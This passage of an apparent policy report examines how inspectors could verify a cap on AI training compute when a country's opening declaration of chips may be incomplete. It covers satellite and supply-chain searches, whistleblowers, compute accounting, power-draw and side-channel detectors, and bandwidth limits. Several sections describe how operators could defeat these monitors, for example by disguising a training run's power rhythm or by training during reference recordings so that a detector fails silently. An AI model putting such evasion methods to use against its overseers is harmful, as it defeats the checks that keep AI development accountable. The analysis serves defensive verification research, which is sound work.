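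Satellite archives are particularly useful when monitoring starts late. Epoch AI uses free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to see when workers cleared a site and put a roof on the building. Inspectors who begin in 2027 could look back at images of a suspicious building under construction in 2023, which the developer can't edit.

### False leads

Even an accurate program will produce many wrong leads when it searches a whole country. Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained programs to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images. The best one averaged 98.2 percent accuracy on data from China. When they used it to search 19.6 million image tiles of southeastern China, it marked about 9,300 of them. They had fewer than 100 Chinese examples to train it on, so most of the 9,300 were probably mistakes or repeated views of the same site. They used a second program to group nearby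 detections.

A search for hidden data centres would have the same problem. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and ten contain hidden data centres. A program that recognises 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings would give inspectors nine real leads and about 1,000 false ones. If inspectors then keep only the flagged buildings that also have suspicious electricity records, and this second test is equally accurate with errors independent of the first's, about eight real leads and ten false ones remain, few enough that inspectors could visit them all.

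### Underground and underwater sites

A developer might try to hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground or under the sea. Scher and Thiergart mention existing geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, which could make a secret underground one less likely.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need about 75 to 100 sealed steel containers on the seabed and a cable carrying 150 to 200 megawatts. Its heat would probably be undetectable from above except in shallow or calm water. An underwater microphone could pick up the hum of its transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, offshore platforms and wind farms hum at the same frequency. Getting that close would usually mean placing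 sensors inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Small underwater vehicles with sonar could confirm what was on the seabed, but an agreement would have to expressly allow them.

Construction would be much easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Inspectors could track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the containers. Teague and colleagues point out that this would miss a site finished before monitoring began, although repair ships would probably have to keep returning to it. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common repairs to such clusters require someone to handle the equipment.

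Teague and colleagues think cheating would be much harder with underwater sites than with underground sites or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. Disguised buildings are probably also the greater concern when the baseline is incomplete, because their construction attracts little attention and staff can make repairs without any unusual activity outside.

### Electricity, cooling and purchase records

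A data centre's electricity use is high and hardly changes between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could list every customer with a large, steady load and check which ones had declared AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate, though probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also have steady loads. Officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

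The method becomes impractical for small sites. The same research estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. Sites that generate their own electricity would also be missing from a utility's records, but in many places the owners of gas turbines and diesel generators need air-quality permits. Epoch AI uses these permits to find how many generators a site has and the power of each. A regulator can require utilities to hand over their records, but in a rival state the government may own the utility.

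Purchase records can lead inspectors to sites that look ordinary from outside. A large cluster needs transformers, cooling units and network switches as well as chips. Teague and colleagues cite a design that uses 292 switches to connect 8,192 AI chips. Deliveries of such equipment to an undeclared address would be a good lead. Inspectors might still find evidence of a site built years earlier, because its owner has to keep buying spare parts.

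Many of these goods have other uses, and small orders attract no attention. A country that makes its own equipment also controls the suppliers' records. Even for AI chips, identifying the buyer doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think further research could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

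Inspectors can also check whether a company's spending matches its declared equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that the company could forge its accounts, but that forgery is harder if its finance staff can report it.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three use devices in or near the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Since devices can't reveal old chips that inspectors haven't found, people who built or worked at a hidden site may be the best source on it.

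Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. Suppliers, security guards and accountants might also know about a hidden site. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent.

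Those figures are too high for a project whose managers choose staff for their loyalty and tell each person as little as possible. AI systems that take over engineering work could further reduce the number of people involved. But a site still needs technicians, and spreading the work across many small sites may require more of them. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowing to remain useful for detecting dispersed computing that satellite images would miss.

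Employees may be unable to report safely if their employer watches their screens or reads their messages. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors run a secure office nearby and that the company be required to send relevant staff there regularly. All visits would last the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could compare the company's declaration with what they knew. A technician might notice, for example, that the declaration omits the building where she works.

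A company might send impostors to interviews or leave out employees who know too much. Inspectors could search publications and social media for employees the company left out, and test whether each interviewee has the knowledge expected for the job. They should also speak to former employees, who may remember sites and training runs from before monitoring began and no longer depend on the company for their pay.

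Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. In 2023 the US financial regulator, the SEC, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers, who can receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to. Baker and colleagues propose paying only after independent confirmation, to discourage false accusations. They also suggest offering asylum, which matters most if the whistleblower's own government is hiding the site. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supports a US bill introduced in May 2025 to strengthen protection for AI whistleblowers.

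In an interview, an employee may unintentionally reveal a violation. Several people can agree on a false story, but their answers may conflict when inspectors ask about details such as who repaired a machine or where a shipment went. Inspectors would have to interview them separately and without a government official in the room, which UN inspectors often couldn't do in Iraq. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

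Baker and colleagues regard satellite images, supplier information and searches for undeclared sites as supplements to their six layers, because a determined violator could get around them. They are more hopeful about combining methods, since someone who builds underwater to avoid satellites, for instance, may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could report the project. They consider it unclear how effective whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence are. But these methods can start quickly, while many of the devices still need years of development.

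### Monitoring by intelligence agencies

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing power without their help. It argues that inspecting declared data centres is of little use unless each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. It also says that governments or companies may want an agreement before better verification technology is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verification.

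The agencies would find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. They would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. The proposal compares this with US agencies tracking nuclear material in support of the IAEA. The Institute for Progress makes a related recommendation to create a joint organisation for Chinese technology, whose targets would include regulators, AI executives, company computer systems and chip makers.

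Unilateral monitoring has an advantage if an opening declaration is incomplete, because the party that wrote the declaration can't refuse the monitoring. A satellite picture from another government led the IAEA to North Korea's waste sites. Baker and colleagues say that the agency has often learned about violations from national intelligence services. They add that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other.

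The Institute for Progress gives no estimate of how many hidden sites its approach would find. Other countries also have difficulty checking a government's intelligence, which the government may distort or get wrong, as the United States did about Iraq's weapons. An agreement should therefore treat intelligence as a reason to visit a site and require inspectors to collect their own evidence.

The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to help AI companies track and mislead foreign spies. If China does the same, each side will find it harder to check the other. Governments could reduce this problem by closely protecting model weights and research while being more open about where data centres are.

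### How far independent methods add up

If several methods work independently and method $i$ finds a hidden site with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding a site with satellite images, 30 percent with electricity records, 40 percent with purchase records and 40 percent through whistleblowers and interviews. The combined chance is

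$$1-(0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6) \approx 87\%$$

In practice, the same precautions can defeat several methods. A state that owns the utility, makes its own equipment and uses a small group of loyal staff weakens three of the four at once. Suppose 30 percent of hidden sites belong to such states, which also disguise them well, so that each method has only a 5 percent chance against them. The other 70 percent are easier to find, and the average chance for each method stays the same:

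| Method | Average | Easier sites | Well-hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 69% | 5% |
| Electricity records | 30% | 41% | 5% |
| Purchase records | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| At least one method | 73% | 96% | 19% |

The combined average is 73 percent, well below the 87 percent from the formula. Even 73 percent is too high for a state that can choose how to hide its site, because it would choose the well-hidden kind, which inspectors have a 19 percent chance of finding. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good data on the real ones because no inspectors have ever searched for a hidden AI data centre. Inspectors could collect some data by asking a friendly government to disguise a test site and having a separate team search for it.

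Adding a method helps little if it shares the weaknesses of the others. A second satellite would add less to the table's 19 percent than a method the state can't influence, such as sales records from foreign suppliers. More methods also mean more false leads. If each of the four wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites, together they will flag about 4 percent. Inspectors could first visit the sites that several methods flag, but they shouldn't ignore those that only one flags, because a well-hidden site is unlikely to show up in several.

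### Espionage, commercial secrecy and civil liberties

Governments will worry that foreign inspectors are spies, and visits to undeclared buildings could expose military secrets. Managed access reduces this risk, since inspectors usually need only enough information to decide whether a building holds many AI chips. Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to national agencies, which already do it, because authorising an international agency to spy would create new risks for every member. Some buildings will still be too sensitive for any foreign visitor. Governments could declare a limited number of these in advance and let inspectors measure their power supply from outside.

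Companies are concerned instead about supplier records, which show who is buying equipment, how much they pay and where they plan to expand. An agreement could have suppliers and owners submit serial numbers and delivery addresses to a computer that both sides had checked and that would report only unmatched entries. The employee interviews that Baker and colleagues propose would similarly exclude code, data and model weights, except through technology that keeps them confidential. These limits should satisfy most companies about routine checks, but an investigation into a missing shipment will reveal something about the customer.

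The civil liberties objection is harder to answer because the search could extend far beyond AI companies. Electricity records show how people use a building, compulsory interviews put pressure on employees, and a government could use a search for chips as an excuse to investigate its critics. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing partly to prevent such overreach. An agreement could also require a judge's approval for searches of private premises and the deletion of records that produce no evidence of a violation. These safeguards depend on independent courts, and some of the states that would need to take part don't have them.

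How intrusive a search is depends largely on the size of the sites inspectors are looking for. To find sites above 10 megawatts, they would examine data centres, factories and other large industrial electricity customers, and hardly any private individuals. To find sites with 100 chips, they would have to examine the electricity use of millions of businesses, with little chance of recognising the right ones. If negotiators decide that such small sites matter, rewarding people who report them would be less intrusive than mass searches and probably more effective.

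## Monitoring the known chips when the baseline may be wrong

While some inspectors search for missing sites, others can start monitoring the chips already counted to find out whether the developer had enough spare chip time for a forbidden training run. That depends on how many chips the developer has and how fast they run, and both figures come partly from a baseline that may be wrong.

### Compute accounting at one site

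Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The unexplained remainder is

$$R = N \times T - V - I$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $T$ the hours in the period, $V$ the chip-hours of work that inspectors have verified, and $I$ the chip-hours they have confirmed as idle.

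Suppose one of the developer's two sites holds 20,000 H100s, and inspectors draw up an account for the first 90 days:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 43.2 |
| Verified training runs | − 17.0 |
| Verified service to customers | − 15.5 |
| Verified small experiments | − 4.0 |
| Confirmed idle time | − 3.6 |
| **Remainder** | **3.1** |

At 40 percent utilisation, a remainder of 3.1 million chip-hours yields about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of a 10^25 cap, so the site passes. But a developer can spread a run over several periods. Over three periods, remainders of this size total 9.3 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes only 7 million. Inspectors therefore have to add up remainders over time and across sites.

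The largest developers have to account for their chip time most precisely, because a given training run takes a smaller share of their capacity. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 4 percent of this site's capacity for a year. For a company with a million H100s, even a run of 10^26 FLOP takes only 0.8 percent.

An undeclared room can make the account wrong even if every other entry is true. If a locked room at the site holds another 2,000 H100s, they supply 4.3 million chip-hours in the same 90 days. The account still shows a remainder of 3.1 million chip-hours, but the real remainder is 7.4 million, which is enough for a run just above the cap.

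Understating performance has the same effect. Suppose the developer says its training code runs at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed, when it could reach 40 percent. At 40 percent, the declared runs need 12.75 million chip-hours instead of 17 million, which frees 4.25 million for something else. Counting the chips again won't reveal this. Inspectors can time the code on the same type of chip, but the developer may have given them code that is slower than it needs to be. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve as an open research problem.

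### Devices on the chip, the network and the power supply

To check the register, inspectors need evidence of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and the three technical ones could provide this evidence.

The on-chip layer uses security features built into the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing protects the data and code on a chip, even from the chip's owner. With these features, chips could log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some versions are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. But the inspectors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the operator keeps the chip in its own building and has plenty of time to tamper with it. *Can Power Draw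 Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's activity don't exist yet. Owners might have to replace insecure older chips, so this layer is least useful for the chips that cause most of the trouble with baselines.

Inspectors also need to know that they are still looking at the same chips. A chip's secret key can be stolen, so Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead. The method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests.

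The second layer is network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare these copies with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording all of a cluster's input and output as evidence that it ran nothing undeclared. The method doesn't test whether the declared work was allowed. A tap can also help correct the baseline if it picks up traffic to chips that aren't on the register.

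A more ambitious version puts a secure processor beside each chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, no commercial data centre appears to use such a device.

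For the third layer, inspectors would measure power use or other physical signals with sensors outside the chips. They would also rerun a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, using the same methods as for past training runs, to check whether the work was genuine and how much compute it took. They would then compare the total compute with the sensor readings.

| Layer | Can it be fitted to chips already in use? | State in late 2026 |
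|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Only if the chips already have secure enough features | Basic features are common, but not proof against a state that owns the chips |
| Network taps | Yes, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip | Proposals and research |
| Sensors with partial re-running | Yes | Simulations and tests on single chips; no trusted clusters |

A monitoring device's location determines how much it relies on the declaration. A sensor on a declared chip can't detect the 2,000 chips in the locked room. A meter on the building's main supply cable would measure their power use too. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would add about 2 megawatts to a site that should draw at most 20 megawatts. Inspectors would notice the extra power only if they knew fairly precisely how much the declared work should use.

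### How much a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should put some limit on how much computation a site can hide. The limit is imprecise because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored. The operator controls all of these, and a meter outside the chip can't measure them separately. The same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

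Kimpson and colleagues calculate $\beta$, the largest hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Hidden work has to fit within the energy that inspectors can't firmly attribute to something else, which limits it to

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hid}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hid}}\,C_{\max}}$$

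Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation are $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$, and $r_{\text{hid}}$ is the lowest cost of a hidden one. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about idle power, cooling and other overheads, and $C_{\max}$ is the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

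$$\beta_{\text{time}} = \gamma\,(1-h)$$

The factor $\gamma$ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. Nvidia's A100, the chip used in the measurements, handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If it spends half its time on declared 16-bit work, it can therefore do as many hidden 8-bit operations in the other half as it could do 16-bit operations in the full time. The smaller of the two limits is $\beta$.

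Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case $\beta$ of 1.16, so inspectors relying on the meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. This figure assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. But the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the declared capacity without using suspicious amounts of energy. $\beta$ fell to 0.059 when inspectors could repeat the declared work under the operating conditions they had observed, and the other restrictions were also the most favourable to them.

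At the site with 20,000 H100s, the same fractions would correspond to 1.8 × 10^26, 6.4 × 10^25 and 9.2 × 10^24 operations over 90 days. Only the last is below a cap of 10^25, and only slightly. The calculation also assumes that the declared work actually ran and that the inspectors know the machine's capacity. If the register understates that capacity, multiplying it by 0.059 gives a figure that is too low.

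### Recognising training from its power use

Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging updates about once a second, and the site's power rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated data centres, five minutes of readings, taken just twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

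They tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but at most 13 percent of runs over a whole day. In small-scale training, it also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. A run that would normally take 7 million chip-hours would then need about 13 to 26 million, which is much harder to fit into an unexplained remainder of 3 million.

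These results come from simulated power readings because the researchers had no recordings from a large data centre. The method also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, so a site that openly does a lot of training would trigger it constantly. It is probably most useful for checking sites that claim only to serve customers.

A probe on one chip's power cable gives much finer detail than a meter for the whole site. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded a single Nvidia H200 running 17 models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for families of models it hadn't been trained on. Against one disguise, its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

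This kind of classifier has to learn from examples of forbidden work, so a disguise that nobody anticipated may defeat it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to one H200 and trained a detector only on permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text). The detector flagged anything that looked different.

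The detector worked on five-second windows. Kimpson chose a threshold that would flag about 5 percent of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work. To avoid reacting to single errors, the detector raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. He then tested it on training disguised in five ways that it had not learned from. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training.

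Kimpson also ran the monitor continuously over a day of recordings in which short bursts of training alternated with text generation. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

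The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. It generated text for less than half an hour without an alarm, so the true rate while generating text could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a probe on each of 20,000 chips would give inspectors about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine the readings.

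An alarm also indicates only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. An agreement that relied on the monitor would have to require operators to declare every kind of work, and inspectors would need a procedure for alarms with innocent causes.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector's reference consists of two sets of recordings of permitted work. The detector learns what the work looks like from one set, and the other is used to set the threshold for how unusual a window must be to get flagged. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or when an operator corrupts it.

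When he left idling out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. He calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice it immediately.

Other errors make the monitor fail without any visible sign. When the first set left out idling but the second included it, the detector treated idling as unusual, and the threshold rose high enough to allow it. The monitor then missed all 188 bursts of training. Because it also raised no alarms on permitted work, it would have looked better to inspectors than the working monitor.

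An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training a model while inspectors record the reference. Once training made up about 5 percent of the recordings that set the threshold, the detector missed every window from the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. It still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it with an obvious example would have concluded that it worked.

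This is a small-scale version of the false-baseline problem. The inspectors accept the other party's account of normal operation, and afterwards a violation looks normal. If a data centre is already running an undeclared training job when the probes are installed, the inspectors may record that job as permitted work.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train during them. They should record over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. They should also regularly test the monitor with known training, including some that closely resembles permitted work. At a large site, the hard part is probably proving that no training happens during the recordings. Inspectors might do this by supplying the prompts themselves and recomputing some of the answers on a trusted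 machine, but they would also have to rule out a second job running alongside.

The experiment was far smaller than any training run a cap would cover. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, while frontier developers use thousands of chips and much larger models. His permitted work all came from that one model, but a real operator might serve dozens, each with its own patterns. None of the disguises had been adapted to defeat his detector, and they did not include the one that was hardest to detect in earlier studies. The probe also did not measure the current that the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board. His results make the method worth testing on a real cluster, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against a state.

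### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors could instead make large training runs physically impractical, which Scher and Thiergart consider one of the more promising options. For example, a site could divide its chips into groups of 128, with very fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that a running model receives and produces, but they would be too slow for training one model across several groups.

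A group of 128 H100s running a trillion-weight model at 10 percent of peak speed produces about 6,400 tokens a second. Sending them at four bytes per token takes 0.2 megabits per second. A limit of one megabit per second would easily allow this, but a single exchange of the model's two terabytes of weights would take 185 days. If the group trained alone at 40 percent utilisation, it would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

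With this approach, inspectors don't need to know what the site did in the past or see any of its code. But they must find every cable and then check that the limits stay in place. Scher and Thiergart think the approach would take only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

Bandwidth limits are less effective against a retained model or a small one. If an undeclared model has already used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, one group could bring it to a cumulative cap of 10^25 FLOP in a little over seven months. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, which the group could send through a one-megabit connection in about a day and a half. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so the permitted bandwidth may have to fall over time. Some legitimate services, such as video generation, need much more bandwidth than text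 generation does.

### Company logs and outside audits

A regulator could start with a company's own records. The basic version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, published on 17 November 2026, needs no new hardware. The company would log the time, chip type and chip-hours of each job. For research jobs, the log would also list the code and datasets, and for jobs that serve customers, the model and the amount of text. The company would sort the jobs into categories, estimate how much compute was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the totals.

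Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a slowdown lowers that research's share of a company's compute from 66 percent to 20 percent. The company would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classifies as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the classification was fair.

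They don't think their basic method is reliable enough for a slowdown, because a company forced to give up research would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but nobody has yet tested this on a company trying to deceive its auditors.

An error of 6 percent would be acceptable for their purpose, since it is small compared with a reduction from 66 to 20 percent, but it would be too large for a cap on single training runs. If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, the developer with 40,000 H100s could misreport 21 million chip-hours a year, enough for three runs of 10^25 FLOP. Idle time matters as much. In the example without a slowdown, 7 percent of compute is idle because of breakdowns, spare machines and racks not yet in use. For the same developer that would be another 25 million chip-hours,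 so inspectors would need to confirm with meters that those chips were idle.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about compute outside the company and about research that the company misclassifies, because both can distort the figures without anyone openly lying. Outside compute also affects the baseline. If a company's log leaves out chips that it rents through a partner, an auditor can check every entry and still get the total wrong. Dean and Larsen therefore suggest that companies state, under legal penalty for false statements, that they don't use outside compute in this way. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully. The penalties are a much weaker deterrent when the company's government wants the violation to succeed.

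### Whether the tools are ready

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They pessimistically assumed, for example, that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Other researchers consider the tools unready, but much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two groups have different agreements in mind.

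Some of the agreements that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today involve pooling resources or sharing knowledge, and inspectors could check those without monitoring what chips compute. A cap on training compute is a rule about computation in data centres. Harack and colleagues do not consider such rules verifiable today, but think they would be after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust.

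Baker and colleagues similarly expect that operators can get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research and development. But they think states could make up for much of the missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access, such as visits and security cameras. They consider many agreements feasible even at short notice if governments want them enough.

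Research has sped up since then. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verification methods, including sensors and repeated computation, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, which co-hosted it. In June MIRI published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), which proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. The paper aims partly to find out where researchers agree about goals and likely threats, which suggests that even the requirements are still unsettled. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August, called for faster development of verification technology and warned that the kind of slowdown it favours would be impossible without preparation now.

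The pessimists are therefore right about a cap that takes effect immediately. In December 2026, inspectors could count chips, install cameras and meters, and check company logs, but they couldn't show a distrustful rival government that 98 percent of a large site's chip-hours went to declared work. A regulator with access to a company's code and staff could come much closer to showing this.

### Shutting sites down until monitoring is installed

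An agreement could require data centres to stop work until their monitoring is in place. Inspectors can verify the stoppage with simple equipment, by opening and sealing the breakers and putting a meter on every supply cable, including those from backup generators. The meters would clearly show if even a small fraction of the chips were working. This check doesn't depend on the site's history, the number of chips on the register, or the operator's claims about the chips' performance.

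Leaving the developer's 40,000 H100s idle would waste about $1 million a day, in addition to lost revenue, assuming each chip costs $45,000 and lasts five years. Customers who rely on the developer's models, perhaps including hospitals and public services, would lose access.

A site could save money by closing one hall at a time to install monitoring. Suppose the 20,000 chips are in ten halls and each installation takes two weeks. The site loses only a tenth of its capacity at a time, but the halls that are waiting run unmonitored for a total of 30 million chip-hours, enough for four training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could reduce this risk by first limiting the connections between groups of chips throughout the site.

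Another compromise would let the chips keep running existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. To enforce it, a government could require companies to use all their compute to run models. This would preserve most services and revenue, but inspectors would again have to distinguish training from other work, which is unnecessary when the power is off.

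In a later version of this idea, governments could shut down a site remotely. As Astral Codex Ten describes *Plan A*, chips would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Older chips without this software would still need seals and switches.

Undeclared chips are the main weakness of any shutdown. If two countries switch off their declared sites and one has kept 32,000 H100s elsewhere, it can still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, while its honest rival can't train anything. This advantage grows the longer the shutdown lasts. Rival states might accept a pause of a few weeks to install cameras, meters and bandwidth limits, but they are unlikely to wait years for better devices unless each is fairly confident about how many chips the other has hidden. A regulator can impose a longer shutdown on a single company,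 whose competitors can take over its customers.

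## Deciding what to do about gaps that cannot be closed

Suppose manufacturers' records show that the developer bought 43,200 H100s, but its opening declaration lists 40,000. Inspectors find 400 of the missing chips in the declared halls, where someone had miscopied their serial numbers. The developer says it sent another 800 to a recycling firm that has since closed. The last 2,000 went to a building rented by a subsidiary, which won't let the inspectors in.

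At 40 percent utilisation, those 2,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days, and the 800 could do so in a year. The inspectors can't ignore either group, but nothing so far proves that the developer cheated.

### Five kinds of gap

| Gap | Evidence that helps to identify it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The chip turns up, or an invoice supports the corrected entry | Correct the entry and check similar ones |
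| Lost records | Unrelated records from the same time are missing too | Rebuild the account from suppliers' and customers' copies |
| Undocumented disposal | Recyclers' receipts, scrap, witnesses, orders for replacements | Count the chips as working until evidence shows otherwise |
| Refused access | The owner also rejects managed access | Set a deadline, then presume a violation |
| Concealment | Forged papers, or chips running at an undeclared site | Secure the site, impose penalties and recheck the whole declaration |

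The direction of the errors can help inspectors tell carelessness from deceit. If honest mistakes were as likely to add chips to a list as to leave them out, the chance that 15 or more of 20 mistakes left chips out would be only 2 percent. But people probably forget real chips more often than they list chips that don't exist, so a lopsided pattern is a reason to look further and doesn't prove deceit by itself.

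When records are lost, what else is missing can help inspectors judge whether the loss was an accident. If a failed storage system wiped out all the job logs for 2023, including some that would have helped the developer, it probably was. If only three weeks of logs from one cluster are missing, inspectors should ask what the cluster was running during those weeks.

Undocumented disposal is harder to resolve, as Iraq found. Inspectors may never learn what happened to the 800 chips, but they can work out an upper limit on what those chips could do. They can't work out a similar limit for a model the developer says it deleted, because another copy may exist.

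### Responding to ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues list responses, from mildest to most severe, to findings that either an honest party or a cheat could have produced. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from all the parties. Studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful. If the answer isn't good enough, inspectors would investigate the site or organisation more closely, for example by checking more chips and interviewing more staff. These investigations burden the inspected party too, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

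Inspectors could then ask for more information than the agreement normally allows. Confidential tests could reveal more than a yes or no answer, and more people could examine the developer's files. The developer's own employees would examine them first, and inspectors would read the developer's code only if that review failed. In an emergency, inspectors could demand that some or all of the developer's computing clusters shut down during the investigation, though this would not affect the 2,000 chips in the subsidiary's building.

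The last option Baker and colleagues list is to impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. This would deter a party from building up a large violation out of many small ones, each too doubtful to punish. But it also punishes honest parties whose records are poor. A 20 percent chance of a $50 million fine costs a party $10 million on average for each doubtful finding, whether or not the party is guilty. That seems fair only if the party could have avoided the doubt, for instance by keeping receipts once the agreement required them.

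### What a search that finds nothing establishes

If inspectors search a country for hidden chips and find none, the chance that it has a hidden stock falls, but not to zero. Let $\pi$ be the chance before the search and $d$ the chance that the search would find a stock that exists. If the search never mistakes an innocent site for a hidden one, the chance afterwards is

$$P(\text{hidden stock} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

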